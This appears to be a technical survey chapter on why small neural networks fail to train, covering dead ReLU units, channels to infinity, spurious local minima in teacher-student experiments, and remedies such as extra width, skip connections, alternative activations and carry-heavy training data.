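| Orthogonal initial weights | Slightly fewer dead starts | A layer can still be negative throughout |

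Rescaling each layer's initial weights does not help either, because multiplying a negative z by a positive number leaves it negative. *Farkas layers* (2019) summarises a follow-up from the same year, in which Lu and colleagues proposed drawing the weights from an asymmetric distribution, which makes a dead start less likely.

### Units that die during training

A unit that starts alive can die during training. One oversized step may push its bias so low that z is negative on every example. Small steps can have the same effect, as *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) shows with a small example in which all the units start in a suitable state. The output weights all end up with the same sign, and after a finite time no unit responds to one of the training examples. If that example's label is $y$, the loss can never fall below $y^2/4$. According to the paper,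 this cannot happen if each output weight starts at least as large as the length of its unit's input weight vector, because the output weights then cannot change sign.

Random noise can also kill a network that has already learned its task, leaving its output at zero. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) studied Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent in continuous time with constant random noise added to every weight. They ran 512 copies of a ReLU network with three hidden layers on two inputs, 1 and −1. Without weight decay, the share of networks with zero output rose towards one over time, and the loss rose with it. They call this neural heat death.

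Dead networks occupy much of the space of weights. In a working network, most changes to the weights alter the output and raise the loss, so training pushes the weights back. In a dead network, many weights can drift without affecting the loss, so noise carries them far away and rarely brings them back. Portilheiro and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of ReLU networks, including those with hidden biases, the long-run probability of zero output goes to one as weight decay goes to zero. With a fixed amount of weight decay, the share of dead networks levels off below one.

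The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and the noise it assumes differs from the noise in ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent has no noise in directions where every example's gradient is zero, so it would neither wander through the dead region nor leave it.

### Two units that imitate a derivative

Smooth activations such as softplus, $\sigma(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, have a nonzero slope everywhere, so their units cannot die in this way. They can fail differently. Suppose two units have almost the same input weights, $w + \varepsilon\Delta$ and $w - \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length one and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let their output weights be $c/2 + a/(2\varepsilon)$ and $c/2 - a/(2\varepsilon)$. The large parts of the output weights have opposite signs, so together the units compute a scaled difference between two nearby values of $\sigma$. As $\varepsilon$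 shrinks, this difference becomes a derivative:

$$\text{output of the pair} \;\to\; c\,\sigma(w \cdot x) + a\,(\Delta \cdot x)\,\sigma'(w \cdot x).$$

The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the inputs multiplied by a gate. With softplus, the gate $\sigma'$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As its weights grow, the pair becomes able to compute this term, which no single softplus unit can do.

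For example, with one input, $w = 1$, $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, the limit at $x = 1$ is 0.731059. Output weights of ±5 give 0.730907, and output weights of ±50 give 0.731057. Making the weights ten times larger shrinks the error about a hundredfold, but no finite weights make it zero.

If this limit suits the data, training keeps moving towards it. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* shows that the gap between the loss and its limiting value is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, while the slope along the path is proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. Doubling the output weights halves $\varepsilon$, which cuts the gap to a quarter and the slope to an eighth. Under exact gradient descent with tiny steps, halving the gap therefore means training for about four times as long in total.

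### How often training enters a channel

The researchers found these paths, which they call channels to infinity, by duplicating a unit in a trained network. If the original output weight is $a$, the copies can have output weights $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$ for any number $\gamma$ without changing the network's output. This gives a line of weight settings, all with the same loss and zero gradient. They then moved the weights slightly off this line and followed the gradient with an accurate differential-equation solver.

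In one network with four inputs and four hidden units, a small move in one direction led to a minimum at finite weights. A move in the opposite direction led into a channel parallel to the line, where the output weights kept growing.

They then trained 4,420 networks from ordinary random starts. Most had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 softplus or similar smooth units, and some had two or three hidden layers of width 4. A run counted as having entered a channel if it met three conditions:

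- The overall size of the weights exceeded 1,000.
- Two units had nearly parallel input weights, with a cosine distance below 0.001.
- More than 90 per cent of each update affected only the weights involved in the channel.

On every data set, a substantial share of runs met these conditions, and the share was higher when the target function was rougher. In the deeper networks, channels appeared in every hidden layer, sometimes in several layers at once. Some channels involved three or more units.

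Entering a channel is not necessarily a failure. The training losses in channels were similar to those at finite minima. In a small example with two units and four weights, the best solution lay at the end of a channel.

However, ordinary optimisers do not get far along a channel. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable where the largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. In a channel the curvature across the path grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so training stalls at a value of $\varepsilon$ roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$. Making the output weights ten times larger would need a step size about a hundred times smaller. Weight decay also stops the movement eventually, because the penalty on large weights outweighs the tiny reduction in loss.

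### Losses that no finite weights reach

In some networks, no finite weights minimise the loss. Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova (2026), in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*, studied networks with one input, one hidden layer and the activation $z^d$. The target is a straight line with a nonzero slope, and the loss is the squared error over an interval. They proved that the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero at any width, but can reach zero only if the width is at least $d$. Below that width, the weights must grow without limit as the loss approaches zero.

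For the cubic activation, $d = 3$, the threshold is three units. A single unit can approximate the target x by using a short, nearly straight piece of the cubic curve and magnifying it:

$$\frac{n}{3}\left(1 + \frac{x}{n}\right)^3 - \frac{n}{3} = x + \frac{x^2}{n} + \frac{x^3}{3n^2}.$$

On the interval from 0 to 1, the loss is about 0.0021 for $n = 10$ and 0.00002 for $n = 100$. The output weight is $n/3$, so it has to grow for the loss to fall.

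One or two units can never match the line exactly, because their x³ and x² terms would both have to cancel. With two differently shifted cubics, that forces both coefficients to be zero and leaves only a constant. Three units are enough, since

$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}(x+1)^3 - \tfrac{1}{3}x^3 + \tfrac{1}{6}(x-1)^3.$$

The single-unit network also has an ordinary local minimum at finite weights, with a loss of 1/75 (about 0.0133). Gradient descent may end there instead, and the theorem does not determine which way a run will go.

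Cubic activations are rare in practice, but Ibragimov and colleagues cite similar results for common ones. With sigmoid, tanh or softplus units, some smooth targets have no optimal finite weights. But with one hidden layer of ReLU units, optimal weights exist at every width if the target is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its steepness is bounded. *Flat Channels to Infinity* gives an example of a ReLU channel, but the target in that example is discontinuous, so it does not contradict this result.

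If no finite weights minimise the loss, $L^*$ must be defined as the lowest value the loss can approach. The optimisation error then stays above zero after any finite amount of training, though it may be too small to matter.

### Telling the cases apart

| What to record | Dead layer | Channel | Finite minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions | The same for every input | Vary with the input | Usually vary with the input |
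| Training loss | Flat, at the variance of the labels for squared error | Falls more and more slowly | Flat |
| Gradient | Exactly zero in the dead layer and below | Small but not zero | Close to zero everywhere |
| Weights | Fixed in the dead layer and below | Two output weights grow with opposite signs | Settle |
| Largest curvature | Not informative | Rises towards $2/\eta$ | Steady |

For ReLU networks, it also helps to measure the share of training examples on which each unit is positive. A share of zero identifies a dead unit, even when the network still works. One or two dead units may be harmless in a wide layer, but at width 2 a single dead unit removes half of the layer. The measurement is most useful just after initialisation and again after the first few hundred steps, because comparing the two results shows whether units started dead or died in training. A new seed is the natural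 remedy for units that started dead, while a lower learning rate may be enough to fix units that died in training.

A channel is harder to recognise because the optimiser may stall near its entrance, long before the weights look unusually large. The best clue is a pair of units with nearly parallel input weights and large output weights of opposite sign. *Flat Channels to Infinity* includes a procedure that can test such a pair:

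1. Calculate $w$, $\Delta$, $\varepsilon$, $a$ and $c$ from the weights of the two units.
2. Halve $\varepsilon$, keep the other four values, and convert back to ordinary weights. This roughly doubles the output weights.
3. Continue training for a while, then repeat.

In a channel, the loss keeps falling from one round to the next while $w$, $\Delta$, $a$ and $c$ settle. Near a finite minimum, the loss instead rises after the jump, and training tends to bring the weights back. The step size must be small enough for the sharper curvature, or the jump will make training unstable even in a channel. The researchers used a differential-equation solver, which adjusts its step size automatically.

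A shortcut is to replace the pair with the function it is approaching, one ordinary unit plus one gated linear unit, and train that network instead. The original network can approximate the new one as closely as desired despite their different architectures, so the new network's training loss is a valid benchmark for the original. The difference between the two losses shows how much the original's loss could still fall by going further along the channel.

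## Spurious local minima and how much extra width removes them

Training can still stop at a spurious local minimum when the network has no dead units or runaway weights. Such minima are easiest to study in a teacher-student experiment where the student has at least as many units as the teacher. The student can then match the teacher exactly, so its representation error is zero. If training also uses the exact expected loss instead of a finite sample, there is no generalisation error, and any loss left at the end is optimisation error.

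### Students with no spare units

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks like the one for |x|, but with many inputs. The teacher has $k$ ReLU units and the student has $m$, and the loss is

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x) - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{ReLU}(v_j \cdot x)\right)^2\right].$$

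The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the teacher's weight vectors $v_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Safran and Shamir proved that this loss has spurious local minima when $m = k$, for every $k$ from 6 to 20. Several earlier papers had analysed this kind of loss hoping to show that it has none.

Their proof starts with a run of gradient descent that has stopped at a loss well above zero. The computed gradient is tiny but never exactly zero, so they had to show that a true minimum lies nearby. Suppose the gradient has length at most $\epsilon$, the curvature is at least $\lambda$ in every direction, and the third derivative is at most $B$. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction then changes the loss by at least

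$$-\epsilon t + \frac{\lambda t^2}{2} - \frac{B t^3}{6}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is small enough, this is positive for some small $t$. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so the lowest point in the ball lies inside the sphere and is a local minimum. The loss cannot fall to zero over such a short distance, so the minimum has nonzero loss. A computer checked these bounds using arithmetic with guaranteed precision. For six units, the minimum is within about a ten-millionth of the computed point and has a loss of about 0.025.

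The result also holds with more inputs than teacher units, and for nearly all randomly drawn teachers when there are enough inputs. To measure how often training reaches these minima, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of teacher and student with up to 20 units. The table gives the share of runs that got stuck in one.

| Teacher units | No spare units | One spare unit | Two spare units |
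| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

A student with 20 units got stuck 94 per cent of the time with a 20-unit teacher, 49 per cent of the time with a 19-unit teacher, and never with an 18-unit teacher. The number of spare units matters here, not the width itself. When the student and teacher had the same number of units, larger students failed more often than smaller ones, and gradient descent always seemed to succeed with fewer than six units.

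The stuck students fitted quite well. Their average loss was between 0.02 and 0.033, whereas the best constant output would leave a loss of 1.02 with six teacher units and 3.41 with 20. A stuck student therefore left only 1 to 2.5 per cent of the variation in the labels unexplained. Someone who saw only one such run could easily conclude that the network was slightly too small. Running several seeds would probably reveal the problem, because no run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01.

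### How a spare unit opens a way down

When a single student unit has to fit two teacher units, one pointing east and one pointing north, its best position is north-east with a length of 1.51, where the loss is 0.0885. Turning it ten degrees towards the east improves its match with the east-pointing teacher unit but worsens its match with the other by more. The loss rises to 0.0955, so training leaves the student unit pointing north-east.

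Replacing this unit with two units of half the length, both pointing north-east, leaves the output the same but lets the halves turn separately. The old minimum is now a saddle, because the loss falls when one half turns towards the east and the other towards the north. After each has turned ten degrees, the loss is 0.0796, and they can continue until each matches one teacher unit and the loss is zero.

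A one-unit student is too small for a two-unit teacher, so its loss of 0.0885 is representation error. When a student with enough units is stuck at a spurious minimum, one of its units must be in the wrong place. At the six-unit minimum, five student units are close to five of the teacher units, while the sixth points roughly away from the teacher unit it should match, with a component of −0.60 in that unit's direction instead of 1. The other five compensate by leaning towards that direction, with a component of 0.31 each, which brings the total to 0.94, close to the correct 1. To reach the right solution, the sixth unit would have to turn round while the other five turn back towards their own teacher units, and any small step that way raises the loss.

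Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that splitting a unit can turn a spurious minimum of these networks into a saddle. If the student has no spare units and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most $k$, splitting at least one of its units has this effect. They could not prove that every minimum satisfies this bound on the lengths, but they ran gradient descent 600 times at each size from 6 to 100 units, and every minimum they found did. At those minima, splitting any of the units made it possible to reduce the loss further.

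A spare unit seems to help by making the bad minima unstable. The splitting argument covers only minima inherited from the smaller network, though, and a wider network can also have new ones. A spare unit does not make the good solutions easier to approach. Without spare units, the loss is bowl-shaped around each perfect solution, but Safran and colleagues proved that with even one, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a perfect solution where all the units are non-zero.

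### Which minima survive

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, classified the minima by the number of anti-aligned student units, which point against a teacher unit. The six-unit minimum above has one. As in that minimum, the aligned units compensate for the anti-aligned ones. Each number of anti-aligned units has its own loss level, so final losses fall into separate bands.

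For a teacher with 17 units, gradient descent from 10,000 random starts ended as follows.

| Anti-aligned units | Width 17 | Width 18 | Width 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (perfect solution) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0 |

Adding one spare unit removes the minima that have a single anti-aligned unit, but some minima with two or more anti-aligned units remain. Huang and colleagues describe these as new structures that cannot be obtained by adding an idle unit to a minimum of the smaller network. The smallest example that Safran and Shamir found has nine student units and an eight-unit teacher, and two of the student units point against the same teacher unit.

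The exact percentages are uncertain. The categories in the table cover only 81 per cent of the runs at width 18, and another table in the same paper gives success rates of 64 per cent at width 18 and 78 per cent at width 19. Both tables show a large improvement over the 13 per cent at width 17. Two spare units may not remove every spurious minimum, since 0.36 per cent of runs still got stuck at width 19. Safran and Shamir saw no failures at that width, but they did only a tenth as many runs.

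Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether the spurious minima were stable. They started networks at these minima, gave the weights a small random push and trained for another 1,000 steps. Networks of the teacher's width stayed close to the minimum, while those with spare units moved away, so the extra width had changed the landscape as well as the odds of a good start. Noise is unlikely to substitute for the extra units, because with many inputs and a small enough learning rate, stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples follows the same path as exact gradient descent and reaches the same minima.

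Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved results about how extra width affects several families of symmetric minima. Giving the student one more unit than the teacher turns every minimum in the most symmetric family into a saddle. Another family, in which one unit plays a special role, exists for teachers with six or more units when the student has no extra units, and only for teachers with eight or more when it has one. With two extra units, this family disappears. These thresholds agree with Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which the first failures appeared at six teacher units with no extra student units and at eight with one.

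Leaving a saddle can take a long time. In the most symmetric family, Arjevani and Field calculated that one spare unit creates downhill directions whose curvature approaches −0.0075 for large teachers. With a step size of 0.1, a small displacement in such a direction grows by 0.075 per cent per step, so it takes about 9,200 steps to grow a thousandfold. The loss curve would look flat during those steps, and someone who stopped training early could mistake the saddle for a minimum.

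### Why very wide networks train

Gradient descent provably reaches zero training loss in networks that are far wider than necessary. The proof relies on the Jacobian $J$, which links small changes in the weights to changes in the $n$ training outputs. If $r$ is the list of errors on those examples, the gradient of half the sum of squared errors is $J^\top r$. When $J$ has full rank $n$, this gradient is zero only if every error is zero. Any smooth point with a zero gradient and a full-rank Jacobian is therefore a global minimum, as Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) note in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*.

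The stuck width-2 network for |x| fails this test, because the rows of $J$ for examples on the neglected side are all zeros.

The neural tangent kernel argument, named by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler in 2018, adds that the Jacobian of a very wide network hardly changes during training. With very small steps, the errors follow the equation

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -JJ^\top r.$$

The matrix $JJ^\top$ is the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above some $\lambda > 0$, the overall size of the errors shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the training loss goes to zero.

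The eigenvalue stays positive because the weights barely move. Suppose the network has $m$ hidden units with output weights of size $1/\sqrt{m}$. If every unit moves by $\delta$ in a helpful direction, the output can change by about $m \times \delta/\sqrt{m} = \sqrt{m}\,\delta$, so a fixed change in the output requires each unit to move only about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Few ReLU units switch on or off as a result, and $J$ stays close to its starting value. In a wide random network, that starting value has full rank as long as no two examples are multiples of each other.

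Proofs of this require an enormous width. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) required a width proportional to $n^6$, along with other factors. Later proofs need less, but still far more than it takes to fit the data. The table below compares the thresholds for 1,000 examples with 50 inputs each, omitting constants and logarithms from the first row and the last two.

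| Width | Value | What the result says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $n/d$ | 20 | Most on-off patterns contain no bad smooth stationary points |
| $2n/d$ | 40 | With smooth activations, weights that fit every label exist |
| $n$ | 1,000 | With suitable fixed hidden weights, training the output weights is enough |
| $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | The weights barely move during training |
| $n^6$ | $10^{18}$ | Gradient descent reaches zero loss, by the 2018 proof |

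The result for width $n/d$, by Karhadkar and colleagues, does not amount to a guarantee for narrow networks, because it counts every pattern of units being on or off for each example. Most of these patterns cannot occur when there are more examples than inputs. By their counting formula, a single unit with 50 inputs can produce only about $10^{84}$ of the $10^{301}$ patterns on 1,000 examples. The patterns that can occur could therefore all be among the theorem's exceptions. The theorem is more informative when there are at least as many inputs as examples, because then every pattern can occur. For a single input, they could list the patterns that do occur, and the required width grows like $n \log n$.

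The kernel argument also doesn't explain why one or two spare units help so much. Safran and colleagues point out that it would require a student whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs just to learn a teacher with a single ReLU unit. The units of a narrow network must move far from where they start, so its Jacobian can change a lot.

### More units, more chances

Another explanation for the benefit of width is luck in the initial weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, deleted its smallest weights and reset the rest to their values before training. The smaller network, often with less than a fifth of the original weights, learned at least as quickly as the full one and reached similar test accuracy. When they gave the same connections new random weights, the smaller network learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

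The small network could represent the same functions both times, so the starting weights must have made the difference. But the main measures were speed and test accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence about the final training loss. In a follow-up, *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues found that the signs of the starting weights were especially important. That fits the results for the |x| network, and also for the Game of Life network, where flipping a few signs made many successful starting points fail.

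Lottery tickets are usually sparse rather than narrow, and the difference may matter. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) narrowed the layers of image networks by removing whole channels. The narrower networks usually did at least as well when trained from new random weights as when they kept their inherited weights. So a narrow network does not always need lucky initial weights, at least when it is still large compared with the networks in the other experiments here.

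Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) showed the effect of width more directly in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, using experiments with sparse parity, where the label is the parity of a few unknown bits in a longer string. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples. They describe width as a parallel search, in which each extra unit is another chance to start near a useful combination of bits. Starting each unit with connections to only a few inputs also helped.

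For example, suppose that 3 of 50 bits matter and each unit starts with connections to 10 random bits. The chance that a given unit covers all three is

$$\frac{10 \times 9 \times 8}{50 \times 49 \times 48} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The chance that at least one unit does so is 6 per cent at width 10, 46 per cent at width 100 and 99.8 per cent at width 1,000. Such a unit gives training a useful starting point but does not guarantee success, because a single ReLU unit cannot compute the parity of three bits. Not every failure in these experiments is optimisation error, because a network trained on few examples can memorise them without finding the rule.

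Restarts can replace extra width when width only gives training more chances to succeed, as with |x|, but width can help more than that. In the experiments with 17 teacher units, one extra student unit raised the success rate from 13 to 59 per cent, about the rate that six restarts at the original width would achieve. In the one-step Game of Life experiments, at the observed success rates, it would take more than 14 restarts to match the effect of tripling the width, which multiplied the number of parameters by only 3.4. Adding a little width can therefore take less compute than trying more seeds.

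These comparisons do not rule out luck, because a wide network contains many overlapping small ones. The threefold Game of Life network contains 45 copies of the minimal network, since there are 15 ways to choose two of its six first-layer units and three ways to choose one of the next three. But luck alone cannot explain why networks with spare units moved away from minima where smaller networks got stuck, so in that setting the extra width also affected training after an unlucky start.

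### Minima that exist at every width

Adding units does not always remove the bad minima. In the |x| example, a network whose weights all start positive gets stuck at any width, but at width 20 the chance that all the weights start with the same sign is only 1 in 524,288. That network has one input and fixed output weights, so it may be too simple to be representative.

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, found a similar problem with two inputs and trainable output weights. The teacher has three ReLU units of equal strength, pointing at 0°, 150° and 240°. For normally distributed inputs and the exact expected loss, the student has a spurious local minimum at every width of three or more. The proof checker Lean has verified versions of their proofs.

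At this minimum for width 3, the student units have directions of about 65°, 190° and 320°, so each lies between two teacher units. The loss calculated at the published coordinates is about 0.0042, or 1.7 per cent of the loss of the best constant output. The loss cannot be zero because the teacher's output has a kink along the line set by its unit at 0°, and no student unit has a kink there.

In the north-east example, splitting the trapped unit allowed its halves to turn apart and lower the loss. Here the result depends on which unit is split. Zimmermann and colleagues give a formula for a curvature whose sign determines whether the halves can lower the loss by turning apart. They can if it is negative, but not if it is positive. At the published coordinates, the curvature is about −0.30 for the unit at 320°, −0.64 for the one at 190° and +0.22 for the one at 65°. Splitting either of the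 first two would therefore allow the loss to fall, but the unit at 65° can be split into any number of copies without making the minimum unstable.

A student of width 100 therefore has a spurious minimum in which 98 units all point at about 65°. Random starting weights spread the units in all directions, so it seems unlikely that this many would end up pointing the same way, but the theorem does not establish how often training reaches such a minimum. It disproves the claim that enough width always removes spurious minima, and is consistent with the experiments in which extra width made failure rare.

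Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that a linear skip connection removes these minima. The connection adds a trainable linear function of the inputs, $b \cdot x$, directly to the output. It helps because

$$\text{ReLU}(-z) = \text{ReLU}(z) - z.$$

A unit whose direction is exactly opposite to the correct one differs from the correct unit only by a linear function. The skip connection can supply that function, so training no longer has to reverse the unit's direction.

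The |x| network is a simple example. If both weights are positive, the plain network gets stuck, but with a skip connection it can compute 2 ReLU(x) − x, which equals |x|. Gradient descent finds this solution because the loss is now convex in the right-hand slope from the ReLU units and the slope $b$ of the skip connection, and the positive weights grow until they add up to 2.

The general theorem has several conditions:

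- Both networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, as well as a linear skip connection (the teacher's can be zero).
- The inputs are normally distributed, and the loss is the exact expected squared error.
- The teacher's output weights are positive, and its weight vectors all lie in one plane.
- The student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher.

Under these conditions, every local minimum at which the student's output weights are non-negative has zero loss. The theorem does not cover minima with negative output weights, and it does not guarantee that gradient descent converges. For finite training sets, the paper gives a weaker version that covers only minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance, and it requires the inputs to be close enough to normally distributed.

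Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the plane condition is unnecessary. If they are right, a skip connection would also remove such minima for the teachers that Safran and Shamir used, whose six or more orthogonal weight vectors cannot lie in a plane. The effect of a skip connection on deeper networks is unknown.

A skip connection can also lower the representation error. For example, a single ReLU unit with a skip connection can fit |x| exactly. So if adding a skip connection lowers a narrow network's training loss, this does not by itself prove that the original network was stuck.

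## Ways to train a narrow network better

Some stuck networks train successfully with a new seed, a few spare units or a linear skip connection. Other remedies limit how far the weights can move, or change the activation, the training data or the labels. Another option is to train a wider network and shrink it afterwards. Several of these methods take more computation than one ordinary run, so a fair comparison gives ordinary training as many restarts as the same computation allows.

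### Keeping the weights close to a good start

As long as the Jacobian has full rank, gradient descent can stop only at a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that tries to keep the network where this holds:

1. Use the mirrored start from their capacity proof, in which the hidden units form pairs that cancel each other's output.
2. Keep the output weights in opposite pairs throughout training. The two units of a pair start with equal input weights, $w_j$ and $w_j'$, which then move separately.
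3. After each gradient step, measure how far the hidden weights $w$ have moved from their start $w^0$. If the distance exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, pull them back along a straight line until it equals $\epsilon$.
4. Keep every $v_j$ above a small positive number, and limit the ratio between the largest and the smallest.

The network therefore computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m/2} v_j\left[\sigma(w_j \cdot x) - \sigma(w_j' \cdot x)\right].$$

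A distance limit could make training stop at the edge of the allowed region even though the loss would still fall further out. The paired weights prevent this. Since the output starts at zero and the region is small, the output is nearly proportional to the distance moved, so going 1 per cent further out would scale up every output by about 1 per cent. Raising all the $v_j$ by 1 per cent has the same effect, and the constraints allow it. If training has stopped, that change cannot lower the loss, so going further out could hardly lower it either.

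From this, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss at any stopping point is at most a constant times $\epsilon^2$, though the constant may be large. They do not prove that the procedure converges to a stopping point. Like their capacity result, the theorem requires a smooth activation and at least $2n/d$ hidden units.

The main test used $n = 1{,}000$ random inputs with $d = 200$ components each, and the label was the square of the sum of the components. The networks had one hidden layer of 20 to 1,200 tanh units. Weights that fit every label exist at all these widths, since each width is above $2n/d = 10$. Ordinary gradient descent still ended with a high loss in the narrow networks, often where the Jacobian had nearly lost rank. The new procedure reached a low loss at every width.

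The improvement probably came mostly from the mirrored start and the paired weights, not the distance limit. The full procedure worked even with $\epsilon = 1{,}000$, which is effectively no limit, whereas adding only the distance limit to ordinary training failed at small widths when the limit was tight. The theorem requires a small $\epsilon$, so it does not explain why the mirrored start and paired weights helped.

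This experiment isolates training loss unusually well, because the networks could not learn the rule and could only memorise the 1,000 labels. Without biases, a tanh network's output changes sign when all the inputs do, while the label stays the same. So no such network can do better on new inputs than always predicting zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on photographs, using an 18-layer residual network and a subset of ImageNet with 20 broad classes. They narrowed the final block from 512 channels to 64, which removed up to 94 per cent of that block's parameters. With their procedure, test accuracy averaged over five seeds stayed close to its level at 512 channels, while ordinary training did noticeably worse in the narrow network. Because the comparison uses test accuracy, some of the procedure's advantage may come from better generalisation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,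 narrowing the block did not make ordinary training fail, and the two procedures performed about equally.

The procedure takes a few extra lines of code and a stored copy of the starting weights, but $\epsilon$ needs tuning. The published settings also need checking because they limit the ratio of the largest to the smallest $v_j$ to 1. That would force all the $v_j$ to be equal, yet the paper reports that the weights never reached this limit.

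### Changing the activation

Ahmed and Davis tested ten activations on the 25-weight Game of Life network, whose ReLU version Springer and Kenyon had rarely managed to train. They trained the networks with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, on fresh random boards with about half the cells alive. A run succeeded if the network got every cell right on 304 validation boards after each of two consecutive updates.

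| Activation | Trainable weights | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | 25 | 0 of 16 each |
| CELU, a smoothed ReLU | 25 | 1 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU | 25 | 4 of 16 |
| Absolute value | 25 | 8 of 16 |
| SiLU, $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$ | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Square | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Quadratic, fixed coefficients | 25 | 78% of 128 |
| Quadratic, trainable coefficients | 29 or 34 | 128 of 128 |
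| PReLU, fixed slope | 25 | 59% of 128 |
| PReLU, trainable slope | 23 | 128 of 128 |
| PReLU, everything trainable | 28 | 124 of 128 |

The quadratic activation is $a + bz + cz^2$, with separate coefficients for each unit. The 34-parameter version trains everything, while the 29-parameter version freezes the ordinary weights after the first layer. PReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope instead of setting them to zero, and its 23-parameter version also freezes those weights. This version has fewer trainable parameters than the ReLU network, so extra parameters cannot explain its success.

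The ReLU failures are optimisation error, because hand-set ReLU weights solve the task exactly. The successes are harder to interpret, because some activations also make the rule easier to represent. Let $s = N + c/2$, where $N$ is the number of live neighbours and $c$ is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. A cell is alive on the next step exactly when $s$ is from 2.5 to 3.5. A single squaring unit can compute $(s-3)^2$, which is at most 0.25 for those cells and at least 1 for all others.

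One absolute-value unit can also pick out this range, and so can one SiLU unit, because SiLU dips below zero before it rises. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so picking out the range takes two ReLU units in the first layer. The minimal network has two first-layer units, so one is spare when the activation is a square, an absolute value or SiLU. A spare unit can make training much easier, as the teacher-student experiments showed.

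PReLU with a fixed slope of 0.25 gives a cleaner comparison. The network has the same 25 trainable weights as the ReLU network, and it still needs both first-layer units because, with a positive slope, PReLU's output never falls as the input rises. Yet 59 per cent of its runs succeeded, compared with none of the 16 ReLU runs, probably because a unit with a negative input still receives a gradient and so cannot die.

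Tanh may have failed in every run partly because of the learning rate, which was the same for every activation. Bibin and Dereventsov's similar tanh network did best at a much higher rate. Success also depended on the density, the share of cells that started alive. The trainable quadratic succeeded in all 16 runs at most densities, but PReLU's successes fell to 1 in 16 when the density was 90 per cent.

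The quadratic activation suits the Game of Life because the answer depends on a count being neither too low nor too high. There is no particular reason to expect the same advantage on tasks without that structure. Leaky ReLU and PReLU are reasonable first choices for other tasks, since they are close to ReLU and take almost no extra computation.

### Changing the training data

A network may fail to learn a rule because the most informative examples are rare. When numbers are added, for example, the hard cases are carries that travel through several columns. Two random digits produce a carry 45 per cent of the time, but a column passes an incoming carry along only when its own digits add up to 9, which happens 10 per cent of the time. A carry that starts in the units column therefore crosses the next three columns in only 0.045 per cent of random additions.

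To train very small adders, Zarechnev made 80 per cent of the early examples carry-heavy, then reduced this share to zero on a fixed schedule. Training also moved from short numbers to longer ones. With this recipe, a 74-parameter transformer learned 10-digit addition on all three seeds. An earlier recipe, with a 30 per cent share of carry-heavy examples, had worked on only about one seed in ten at 75 parameters.

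The earlier recipe removed the extra carry-heavy examples once accuracy passed 90 per cent. When the share of these examples was large, accuracy fell after they were removed, the recipe added them back, accuracy rose, and the cycle repeated. The fixed schedule avoids this cycle because it does not depend on accuracy.

If the success rate had still been 10 per cent, there would have been a one in a thousand chance of three successes in a row. But three successes are also consistent with a true rate as low as 37 per cent. The share of carries, the schedule and the architecture all changed between the two versions, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

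Later changes to the architecture reduced the model to 57 parameters, and it got all 10,010 test additions right. Zarechnev's repository lists only one working seed for that size, so the success rate is unknown. Zarechnev also describes the write-up as a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper". Training takes about five minutes on one graphics processor, so running 50 seeds would take about four hours and give a much better estimate of the success rate.

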